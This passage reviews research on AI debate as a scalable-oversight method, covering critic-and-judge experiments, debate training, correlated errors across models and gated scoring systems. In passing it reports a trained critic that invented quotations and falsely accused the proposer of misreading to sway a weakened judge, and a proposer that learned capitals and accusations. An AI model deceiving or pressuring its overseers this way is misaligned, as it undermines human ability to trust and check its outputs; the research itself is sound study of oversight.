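Kenton and colleagues tested this broadly in 2024, with weaker models judging stronger ones. Besides tasks that hid a text from the judge, they used two-choice questions in mathematics, coding, logic and image understanding. Debate beat consultancy, but when nothing was hidden, it did not consistently beat the judge answering alone. Judges became somewhat more accurate as the debaters became stronger, which Kenton and colleagues took as a reason for optimism. They noted that they had not trained any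 model through debate.

### A critic who may agree

Elasky and colleagues chose two tasks whose answers a program can check. One was a set of 976 competitive-programming problems, in which a solution counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. The other was ARC-AGI-2, a set of 120 puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. An answer counts as correct only if every cell is right.

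A strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution. A critic, run on the same model, read the solution and decided whether to agree with it. The proposer and critic then gave two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model from the same family judged whether the solution was correct. The judge could see the problem and the full solution throughout.

The main baseline was open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own solution unopposed. Elasky and colleagues also tried two shorter formats, one in which the judge saw only the solution and one in which it also saw the critic's opening statement but no later speeches.

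### Measuring a judge that tends to say yes

Suppose a proposer gives 100 answers, of which 70 are right and 30 are wrong. A judge that approves all of them is correct 70% of the time but catches none of the wrong ones. A more discerning judge that approves 55 of the right answers and rejects 15 of the wrong ones is also correct 70% of the time, so accuracy can't distinguish the two.

Elasky and colleagues therefore used macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for right and wrong answers. The F1 score for wrong answers is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the judge's rejections that were correct) and recall (the share of wrong answers the judge rejected). The formula is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so the score is low if either is low. The F1 score for right answers is calculated the same way from the judge's acceptances.

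| Judge | F1 on right answers | F1 on wrong answers | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0.82 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Approves 55 of 70 right answers, rejects 15 of 30 wrong ones | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Approves 70 answers at random | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The last row shows the problem that a reader raised when the results appeared online. The judge that guesses scores nine points higher than the one that approves everything, though neither can tell right answers from wrong ones. Consultancy makes judges approve answers more often, so debate could look better on this measure simply because its judges reject more of them.

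In their reply, Elasky and colleagues calculated how judges would score if they approved solutions at random, at the rates observed in the experiment. For one pair of models on the programming problems, judges approved 79% of solutions after debate and 86% after consultancy. Random approval at those rates would produce a gap of about one point between the debate and consultancy scores, while the actual gap was 14 points.

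They also reported balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers approved and the share of wrong answers rejected. Guessing gives 50% on this measure at any approval rate. Debate still led wherever it had a clear lead in macro-F1, so the objection does not account for the main result. In mathematics, however, debate's lead over consultancy for the strongest Qwen pair was 15.5 points of macro-F1 but only 6.3 points of balanced accuracy and 2.5 points of ordinary accuracy.

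### Where debate helped

The mathematics results come from *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a June update that added competition problems from three collections. The table gives macro-F1 multiplied by 100.

| Task | Debater / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
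| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
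| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

On code and logic, debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points for three pairs. It made no detectable difference for the other two, whose samples were large enough to rule out a gain of more than about three to five points.

Debate's gain over consultancy for the larger Qwen pair on code depends partly on the judge's prompt. Elasky and colleagues originally instructed the judge to treat the proposer's defense as biased and to work through an example itself. When they removed these and similar instructions, the consultancy score rose from 69.2 to 77.4, while the debate score barely changed. The gain fell from 14 points to 7.3, and they regard the smaller figure as more reliable. They did not repeat this check on the logic puzzles, so the gains there could also be smaller under another prompt.

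Extra computation doesn't explain the gain on code. Giving the judge two independent consultants, who each solved the problem and defended their own solution, did not reliably help the larger Qwen pair and made the smaller pair's judge worse.

Debate helped less on mathematics than a comparison with consultancy suggests. For the gpt-oss pair, debate beat consultancy by 6.4 points, but a judge that saw only the solution did just as well as one that read the debate. The consultant's speeches had persuaded the judge to accept wrong answers, and the critic only reversed that effect. For the larger Qwen pair, debate did beat showing the judge only the solution, but by about five points on mathematics, compared with 17 on code.

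### Fewer wrong answers accepted

When debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong solutions. On the three successful code and logic pairs, wrongful approvals fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points compared with consultancy, while wrongful rejections stayed about the same. This fall is probably measured as a share of all verdicts, because it is so close to the gain in overall accuracy (7.6 to 10.9 points). Elasky and colleagues call it a fall in the false positive rate, which is normally a share of the wrong solutions only. If it is a share of all verdicts, judges stopped accepting about a quarter of the wrong solutions, since only 26% to 40% of the solutions were wrong.

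A critic can make the judge's task easier by giving the judge something small to check. A judge has to be confident that a program works on every possible input to approve it, but can reject it after checking a single failing input suggested by the critic. On the grid puzzles, the critic could point out that the proposer's rule did not fit one of the grids.

The judge's starting tendency also matters. When shown only a solution, Claude Opus 4.5 tended to reject correct solutions to puzzles it could not solve itself. Adding the critic's opening statement raised its approval of correct solutions by 33 points and of wrong solutions by 8.5 points. For the larger Qwen judge, adding the critic's opening statement barely changed approval of correct solutions but cut approval of wrong ones by 35 points.

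### Two conditions for a gain

Debate doesn't always help when the debaters are much better at the task than the judge. On code, the larger Qwen debater's solve rate was 8.5 points higher than its judge's, and the larger gpt-oss debater's was 8.7 points higher, but debate helped only the Qwen pair. Having debaters that are better at checking solutions than at writing them isn't enough either, because that was true of every debater in the study.

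Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions that must both hold. One is that the critic is better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when seeing only the solution. The critic had a clear advantage in the three successful pairs. In the smaller Qwen pair it led by only 0.7 points, and in the gpt-oss pair it was slightly behind.

The other condition is that the judge checks the critic's statement instead of trusting it. To measure this, the researchers reviewed samples of correct verdicts and recorded whether the judge had worked through the problem itself. The table gives the percentage in which it had.

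| Debater / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B, code | 94 | 99 | 97 | 98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash, logic | 78 | 88 | 100 | 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5, logic | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B, code | 67 | 82 | 16 | 31 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B, code | 61 | 67 | 25 | 53 |

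Each figure has a margin of error of roughly 10 to 13 points, but the fall for gpt-oss is far larger. Its judge usually checked a solution when no critic was present, but mostly summarized the two sides' arguments once a critic had spoken.

Because they had only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues describe their explanation as a hypothesis that fits their data. Both conditions, a better critic and a judge that checks, held in three pairs, and neither held in the other two. No pair met only one condition, so the experiment can't show whether both are necessary. The three successful pairs also include the most capable models, and the logic puzzles were much harder than the programming problems.

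### Checking or copying

The gpt-oss results raise some doubt about the second condition. The gpt-oss judge checked far less often when a critic was present, yet its score hardly changed. We would expect this if the judge had copied the assessment of a critic as good as itself. If the critic had been better, copying it would have improved the judge's score without any checking.

Even the judges that seemed to check may have been copying to some extent, because a judge can write out a long derivation and still steer it towards the critic's verdict. In the successful pairs, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's. In the June update, the larger Qwen judge's recall, apparently the share of verdicts it got right, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of this difference arises because critics tend to fail on harder problems, but the update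 concludes that the judges were probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time, despite instructions to verify solutions for themselves.

Copying works in this experiment because the critic has no incentive to deceive. It may agree with the proposer, and nobody has trained it to win. The reader who questioned the metric also objected that the format sounded like a "scaffolded grader" and that oversight research needs to test debaters who are real opponents. Elasky and colleagues accept that their format is not adversarial and plan to train models in both adversarial and cooperative debate. In the cooperative version, a proposer and critic who agree get no reward if they are right, and both are penalized if they are wrong.

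The 2026 training runs of Kenton and colleagues show why a judge needs to check the claims of a critic that is rewarded for getting solutions rejected. Their critic learned to object whether or not it had found a mistake, and by the end of training it did so even when prompted to confirm correct solutions. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words, the critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question. The judge often believed it.

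The same adversarial pressure helped a judge that could reason at length. Without a critic, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 during training, and it accepted unjustified claims. With a critic, it kept working through solutions step by step. Peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% when a program checked the answers during training. Neither study fully explains why a critic led this judge to keep checking but led gpt-oss to stop.

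### What a reply adds

In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the critic's opening statement provided almost all the benefit. For the three successful code and logic pairs, judges who read only the opening gave the same verdict as judges who read the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. For labeling answers, Elasky and colleagues suggest a shorter procedure in which one model answers, another checks the answer once, and the judge reads both. Arnesen and colleagues had also found that a second speech added nothing on hidden-text questions.

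This is weaker evidence against the 2018 argument than it may seem, because a critic whose goal is accuracy gives the proposer few lies to rebut. Most of the critic's errors were approvals of wrong solutions, which the proposer had little reason to dispute.

Letting the proposer reply to the critic helped in training when the judge was weak and the critic was an opponent. Kenton and colleagues found no advantage in these replies when the judge could reason normally. With the weakened judge, replies kept verdicts more accurate and brought the trained model's accuracy close to its level with the normal judge and no reply. The weakened judge also focused more on the mathematics when the proposer could reply. However, the proposer learned to use bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic in its replies.

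The value of training the critic is also uncertain. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026) imitates debate training by generating many versions of each speech and selecting the ones that win. According to Kenton and colleagues, adding a critic improved accuracy in that study, but selecting better critics through self-play added little. In their preliminary runs, a fixed critic from outside the training process did no better than no critic. A single critique may therefore be enough to label an answer today, but a proposer trained against a fixed critic can learn to give flawed answers that the critic misses.

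### Wider gaps in ability

The judges discussed so far were perhaps one model generation behind the debaters. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) examines what happens as that gap changes, treating oversight as a contest between an overseer and a stronger system whose outcome depends on each player's general ability. In the debate version, two models argued over questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The judge did better as its general ability rose, but the debaters' results stayed flat, as one would expect in a zero-sum game.

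A more capable judge is also less likely to start with the misconception, which makes the first result less reassuring. The test also relied on the assumption that both debaters would genuinely oppose each other.

The study compared debate with three other contests, including one about backdoors hidden in code. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but every method became less successful as the overseen system grew stronger. This is compatible with the idea that a critic must know more than the judge to be helpful, because the larger that difference is, the less of what the critic says the judge can assess.

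### Letting the experts settle it

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* proposes a way to spare the judge much of this work. Two expert models that disagree look for the crux of their dispute, the premise or step it depends on. After each exchange, either expert may keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and the judge then gives the final answer.

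The experiment used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions, many at graduate level, on which two experts disagreed and exactly one was right. The table shows average accuracy for two weak judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

| | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two separate consultants | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
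| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Better expert alone | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Random guessing would give 50% accuracy, so on average debate barely helped these judges tell which expert was right. They did better when they read two cases written separately. Accuracy ranged from 33% to 69% depending on the questions, the experts and the judge.

The cooperative method did much better than debate, but the judge contributed little to that result. The experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge adopted their shared answer in 605 of 607, so its accuracy was essentially that of the experts' consensus. A supervisor who already knew which expert was better would have done slightly better on average by trusting that expert and skipping the discussion.

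How often the experts agreed on the right answer depended on which of them gave way. GPT-4o switched to the other expert's answer in 86% of its recorded moves. Half of its moves were from a wrong answer to a right one, and 36% were from a right answer to a wrong one. On the hardest questions, from the test Humanity's Last Exam, the consensus between GPT-4o and Claude was right only about 38% of the time, while judges who heard from two separate consultants were right 57% of the time.

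The paper assumes that the experts are generally trying to find the truth, and says that debate would be similarly vulnerable if they weren't. Debate may be less vulnerable than that. A dishonest expert could persuade the other to agree to a false answer, and the judge would then accept it without hearing an objection. In a debate, the honest expert would keep objecting, though these judges might not understand the objection.

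### People judging unfamiliar science

A person lacks expertise in a different way than a small model does, and debate may affect the two differently. Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. No text was hidden from the judges, so the debaters' advantage was what they already knew. One topic was supersonic aircraft. A participant who thought these aircraft had never existed would tend to believe that American policy on them in the 1970s concerned exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market.

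About half of the participants began with a false general belief of this kind. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, which is only a little better than guessing. Among participants who questioned a single consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Accuracy rose more, from 45.8% to 65.3%, when the researchers combined the votes of groups of judges and gave more weight to confident votes. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve their accuracy further.

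Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy here, unlike in the detective debates of Liu and colleagues. Of the participants who were at least 85% confident after reading, 75% were right, but this group made only 28% of the judgments. The detective debates included arguments that the researchers had written to mislead, which may be why confidence was less useful there.

Most model judges gained little, and some lost a lot:

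| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate is promising for human supervisors and doubtful for weaker models. But the larger models already knew most of the answers, so they had little to learn from a debate in which one side always argued for something false, while people had far more to learn. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers instructed the models to hold a true or false general belief, which lowered their starting accuracy to about 50%. Debate then raised the accuracy of two of the five larger models by seven to ten points and barely changed that of the rest. The comparison is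 still imperfect because a model told to believe something false may keep defending it just to follow the instruction.

### Separating an advantage from the ability to use it

In one experiment, Elasky and colleagues changed only the judge in their programming debates, replacing Qwen3.5-35B with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters. With consultancy, the judge's score rose from 69.2 to 80.5. With debate it stayed at about 84, so the benefit of debate fell from 14 points to 3.3. The critic's statements were identical in both cases, but the larger judge could work out more without them. This is good evidence that the size of the gain depends on the critic's advantage over the judge, at least when the judge can follow the critic.

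Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train a critic on a fixed set of solutions. The critic learned to classify the solutions accurately when it was rewarded for doing so itself, but it improved slowly when it was rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too hard to change or too noisy. A critic can therefore recognize a mistake and still fail to convince the judge of it.

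The disagreement study seems to show the same problem in a more severe form. Its judges answered only about 20% of the questions correctly on their own, so the experts had a very large advantage, yet after debate the judges' accuracy was close to that of a coin toss. These questions probably differ from the programming problems in how hard an objection is to check. A judge that can't write a program can often still run one input through it, but an objection to an answer in graduate chemistry may rest on a fact or an inference that a small model can't assess, however clearly the critic states it.

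Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge, and whether the judge checks what the critic says, before relying on debate for a new kind of task. The first measurement requires a sample of problems with known answers. They hope debate will eventually be useful for research plans or experimental designs, but such a sample is hard to obtain for these tasks, and a critic's advantage on code may not carry over to them.

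## Errors that both debaters share

Debate exposes a false claim by giving one side a reason to attack it. If both debaters believe the claim, neither attacks it, and the judge may never learn that it was open to doubt. SocraSynth relies on such shared errors being rare. Chang writes that "the likelihood of two agents aligning on a false premise is extremely low", but offers no measurement to support this.

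The premise is plausible for some errors, such as an invented court case, which a second model is unlikely to invent too. The premise is much less plausible for a popular misconception, which both models may have learned from similar text. Debaters can also pick up errors from each other, as Claude seems to have done when it repeated GPT-4's claim that the jaundice patient had no fever.

### The chance that nobody objects

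Suppose two models each wrongly accept 10% of the false claims they see. If their errors are independent, both will accept the same false claim 10% × 10%, or 1%, of the time. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + r √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and r is the correlation between the errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the models are wrong about exactly the same claims. With two error rates of 10%, the formula gives:

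| Correlation of errors | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models accept the false claim | 1% | 2.8% | 4.6% | 8.2% | 10% |

When the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.4, the second model misses 46% of the first model's errors, compared with 10% when the errors are independent. Chang's premise therefore holds only if the models' errors are roughly independent or the models make very few mistakes.

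### How many independent opinions a panel is worth

The same reasoning applies to larger groups. Give each of n models a 1 when it is wrong and a 0 when it is right, and let v be the variance of that number. If the errors are independent, the variance of the group's average is v/n. If the average correlation between two models' errors is r, the variance is instead

v(1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

An independent panel of m models would have a variance of v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective panel size:

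m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five models with a correlation of 0.8 count as 5/4.2, or about 1.2 independent models. With a correlation of 0.2, they count as 5/1.8, or about 2.8. Adding more models can't raise the effective number of independent models above 1/r, where r is the correlation. That limit is 1.25 in the first case and 5 in the second.

The derivation assumes that all the models have the same variance, which for right-or-wrong answers means similar error rates. It also matches only the variance of the average, not the chance that a majority is wrong. If three models are each wrong half the time and no two models' errors are correlated, their effective size is 3, but all three could be wrong at once 25% of the time or never, depending on the joint distribution of their errors. Estimating r also requires questions with known answers, which may not resemble the questions that need oversight.

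Chang and Chang now recommend reporting a panel's effective size instead of its number of models. They expect the effective size to approach 1 when every member is the same model. This expectation is hard to reconcile with the SocraSynth premise, since GPT-4 played both sides of Chang's policy debate.

### How often models make the same mistakes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the effective size of a panel of nine models from seven companies. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to 2.2 models with independent errors. A second method, which doesn't assume that every pair of models is equally correlated, gave almost the same result. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation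 to 0.46.

All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Kohli estimates that independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. But "wrong" means disagreeing with the majority of 100 people, and the sample was deliberately chosen to include many pairs on which people were divided. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models' effective size was still only 2.7.

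*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, while choosing randomly among the wrong options would give 33%. Some overlap is natural because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Mistakes in the answer key would also look like shared errors.

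More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Better debaters should make fewer mistakes, but their opponents may be less likely to catch the ones that remain. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 problems, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models got wrong. On some of them, every model chose the same wrong answer.

### Discussion among similar models

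Early research on shared errors looked at debates in which models revise their answers until they agree. *Multi-LLM Debate* (Estornell and Liu, 2024) models an agent that treats every other agent's answer as further evidence about the question. If many agents give similar answers, those answers outweigh the question itself. Copies of one model can therefore keep reinforcing their first answer, although ten copies provide little more information than one. Estornell and Liu also prove, within their model, that the group's expected accuracy falls as more agents share a misconception. In their experiments, agents were more likely to give an answer when more of the previous answers agreed with it.

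In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) asked how much of the benefit of such discussions comes from just having several answers. They had five copies of a small model answer questions from seven test sets, then compared a vote on the first answers with a vote after discussion. The table gives each model's average accuracy, using the discussion format that worked best for it.

| Model | One agent | Vote after two rounds of discussion | Vote without discussion |
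|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

For Qwen, the vote's entire lead over discussion came from the arithmetic questions, where the vote scored 99% and discussion 76%. On the other six sets, both averaged about 73%, although discussion required far more text.

Choi and colleagues explain the result with an urn model. Suppose 60% of the balls in each agent's urn stand for the right answer. Each agent draws a ball to choose its answer, then adds a matching ball to its urn for every answer it sees. On average, 60% of the new balls also stand for the right answer, so the share can rise or fall in any one discussion, but its expected value stays at 60%. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

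Majority voting cancels out random mistakes, but it makes a mistake that most agents share more likely to prevail. If five agents choose independently between two answers and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 68% of the time. If a shared misconception lowers each agent's chance to 40%, the majority is right only 32% of the time.

Debate depends on agents evaluating reasons, but the agents in the urn model only count answers. An agent that recognized a good argument would move towards the truth on average, so the theorem can't show that argument is useless. The experiments are better evidence that these small models rarely benefited from one another's arguments, since their average accuracy barely changed from round to round. Having agents favor the previous round's majority answer improved the discussions, but never made them better than a plain vote.

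Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, studied a newer model, GPT-5.5 Chat. Three copies of the model judged whether a piece of evidence supported a claim, one as a skeptic, one as an advocate for the claim and one as a subject expert. They answered separately, read each other's arguments and answered again. Fixed rules, mainly a majority vote, then produced the verdict.

| Pair of roles | Correlation of errors |
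|---|---|
| Skeptic and advocate | 0.52 |
| Skeptic and expert | 0.65 |
| Advocate and expert | 0.86 |

The average is 0.67, which gives the panel an effective size of about 1.3. Second-round arguments were usually very close in meaning to something an agent had already said. Ji also tried seven rewrites of the instructions on 120 items, and 49 stayed wrong under the original and all seven rewrites. The study doesn't show whether debate beat a single judge, because the single judge was a different model, GPT-5 mini.

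### When one side has to object

Kohli and Kim et al. both measured correlations between the mistakes models make before any discussion, so their findings apply to judged debate too. The results on conformity apply less directly, because a debater with an assigned side can't adopt its opponent's answer, at least until someone lowers its contentiousness, as in SocraSynth and EVINCE.

Assigning the debaters opposite sides guarantees an objection, but the objection may miss the error. In the invoice example, suppose Alice and Bob both misread the last invoice as 16 instead of 6. Both get a total of 104, when the true total is 94. If Bob is free to agree, he does, and the judge accepts the wrong total. If he has to oppose Alice, he must dispute one of her two subtotals, although both look right to him. He has to guess again in the next two rounds, so he reaches the misread invoice one time in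 eight, which is as often as the judge would find it by opening one invoice at random.

In a free-text debate, Bob would probably attack something else. If he persuaded the judge with a bad objection, the verdict against Alice would be right by luck. Training on that verdict would reward the bad objection without teaching either model to read the invoice correctly.

Experiments with two assigned answers avoid part of this problem because the researchers ensure that one answer is right. In real use, nobody knows the right answer in advance, and both sides could defend wrong ones. Shared errors are a greater risk in formats that let the critic agree. The critic in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, for instance, erred mostly by approving wrong solutions.

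The judge may share the error too. When Kim and colleagues marked models' work against another model's answers, the accuracy of weaker models was overstated because the judge accepted wrong answers that matched its own. The effect was often larger for models from the judge's own company. A debater that did notice such an error would have to persuade a judge that already accepted it.

### Making errors less alike

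The measured benefit of using models from different companies is small. In Kohli's panel, the correlation between two models' errors was about 0.44 when they came from the same company and 0.39 when they came from different companies. The three most correlated pairs all combined models from different companies, and the most correlated of these was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models by training simple classifiers to read true-or-false judgments from the models' internal activations. With one kind of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of classifier, that share rose slightly. The benefit is small because, according to the formula, correlation accounts for only about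 half of the shared errors, and the rest come from each model being wrong fairly often. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a supervisor would do better to test particular pairs than to assume that choosing models from different families is enough.

Mixing models didn't clearly help discussions either. Estornell and Liu ran ordinary debates on four test sets, using either six copies of one model or three copies each of two models. In all 12 comparisons, the mixed group did worse than six copies of the better model. On questions about common misconceptions, the mixed groups also scored below the average of the two single-model groups, so a supervisor who didn't know which model was better would have gotten higher scores on average by picking one at random.

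People may share fewer errors with each other than models do. Kohli estimates that a panel of people has about twice the effective size of the model panel. But the comparison favors people because it treats their majority answer as correct, so it doesn't count mistakes that most of them share.

Giving debaters separate evidence could help when an error comes from a missing or misleading source. Debaters who consult different sources are less likely to both repeat one source's mistake, unless one source was copied from the other. Ji recommends separate evidence but did not test it. The code-judging experiment in *Unanimity Without Persuasion* suggests that debaters should receive this evidence before they see each other's verdicts.

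Assigning debaters opposing roles has some measured effect. Ji's skeptic and advocate have an effective size of 1.3 as a pair, compared with 1.1 for the advocate and expert. The correlation between skeptic and advocate was as low as 0.29 on one set of claims from Wikipedia, but 0.98 on a set where each item combined four claims. On that second set, the panel rejected almost everything, including 96% of the items that the evidence supported.

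A lower correlation doesn't prove that the skeptic found errors the others had missed, because a skeptic that rejected claims at random would also make different mistakes from the advocate. Chang and Chang treat it as an open problem whether roles and contentiousness settings can provide the benefits of real differences in belief. To settle it, researchers would need to count how often a model assigned to oppose catches the errors that the same model makes when it answers freely.

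### Why the transcript looks sound

Suppose both sides of the bridge debate assume that the steel supports are sound and argue only about cost, the closure and the bridge's history. The transcript could be identical whether the supports were sound or had rusted through, so a scorer who relies on the transcript alone has no basis for scoring the two cases differently.

When both debaters start from the same false premise, the debate will probably still score high. The premise looks like common ground, and the arguments built on it look consistent. CRIT's validity mark would be high, and the plan would pass a gate that requires sound supports unless the judge checked those supports independently. EVINCE's convergence measures would register agreement. Chang and Chang's newer warranted convergence ratio tracks whether new evidence accompanied changes in belief, but there is no change to track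 when both sides start with the same mistake.

Questioning the models again can reveal some of these errors. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model separately about a claim and its opposite, such as whether one number is smaller than another and whether it is larger. A model that says yes to both must be wrong about one, so researchers can detect the error without knowing which answer is wrong. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, the researchers caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors this way, depending on the test set.

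The check misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one. Their answers are then consistent, and Gorbett and colleagues prove that verdicts alone can't distinguish this from both models being right.

They also trained a detector on the models' internal activations to find false claims among the claims that both models accepted. Given one false claim and one true one, it ranked the false claim as more suspicious about 82% of the time on familiar kinds of questions, but only about 65% of the time on new ones. Using both models' activations worked no better than using one model's. Classifiers trained only to tell true statements from false ones were more accurate, reaching 90% on the familiar questions. This fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that a critic helps when it is better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers.

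## What gated scoring adds and what it leaves unsolved

Since EVINCE, Chang and several co-authors have moved from scoring whole debates towards gates. They have tested some of these gates and only specified others.

### Two thresholds for every argument

MACI, the system in *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (October 2025), filters the debate as it goes along. In each round, the program gives every argument i an evidence score q and a CRIT score. The argument enters the debate record only if

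q_i ≥ τ_Q and CRIT_i ≥ τ_CRIT.

The thresholds start at 0.50 for evidence and 0.30 for CRIT. The program discards any argument that falls below either one, so debaters don't see it in the history they receive in the next round. An argument with a perfect CRIT score and an evidence score of 0.4 fails, even though its scores average 0.7. When further debate stops making the combined answer more certain, the program raises both thresholds, up to a limit.

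The evidence score measures how closely the passages an argument cites resemble relevant evidence. An encoder turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning. The program averages these vectors and takes the cosine of the angle between the average and a target vector for relevant evidence. Passages about the right subject score high whether or not they are true. For example, "the supports are sound" and "the supports have rusted through" could get similar scores because they share a subject and some words.

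The CRIT gate scores the argument itself, but strengths can still outweigh a fatal flaw because the score is the plain average of marks for evidence, logic and relevance. An argument with no evidence and full marks for the other two scores 0.67, more than twice the starting threshold. The judges also don't see the opponent's text, to limit bias. If side B quotes a report that the bridge's supports have failed, the judge scoring side A's repair plan does not read that objection.

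The main test used 1,500 symptom lists covering 30 diseases. The table shows the results when the researchers removed one part of the system. Calibration error is the typical gap between a system's stated confidence and its accuracy.

| Version | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 77.8% | 0.081 |
| No evidence gate | 72.6% | 0.121 |
| Equal weight for both debaters | 74.8% | 0.094 |
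| Contentiousness always high | 73.9% | 0.112 |
| Contentiousness always low | 71.8% | 0.099 |

Removing the evidence gate lowered accuracy by 5.2 points, which is the best direct evidence for a gate in Chang's work. The drop may come more from losing the gate's filtering of irrelevant passages than from losing any ability to catch fatal errors. The experiments never remove only the CRIT gate, which judges reasoning, so its contribution is unknown. The results may also be less precise than a sample of 1,500 cases would normally give. The two debates that the paper describes in detail concern the dengue and hepatitis patients from the EVINCE work. If all 1,500 cases come from that collection, which has fewer than eight distinct cases per disease, most of them are duplicates.

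A second experiment rated the political slant of 619 news articles from −2 to 2. Without the evidence gate, the average distance from a neutral rating rose from 0.12 to 0.29. The paper counts this as more bias, but a slanted article should not get a neutral rating.

Three judge models scored 150 arguments to test the reliability of CRIT. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Swapping the main judge for one from another company changed the winner in only two or three of 100 debates, all of them close. The paper calls this level of agreement acceptable for research and concludes that CRIT should serve as a soft weight, not a "hard oracle". Yet the published algorithm discards any argument below the CRIT threshold, so the choice of judge can decide whether an argument near the threshold counts. The paper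 adds that weaker judges may be less stable.

### Checking the steps without knowing the answer

*RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) tested a narrower check, in which an auditor model reads another model's reasoning and assesses whether the steps support the conclusion. The auditor doesn't have the right answer, which makes the test realistic, since a supervisor usually won't have it either.

In one example, a model adds 20 and 25, gets 45, but answers 50 because the user had suggested it. The auditor points out the contradiction, and the model corrects itself. On 500 school mathematics problems, misleading hints like this lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 96.2% to 90.2%. A firmly worded audit raised it to 96.6%.

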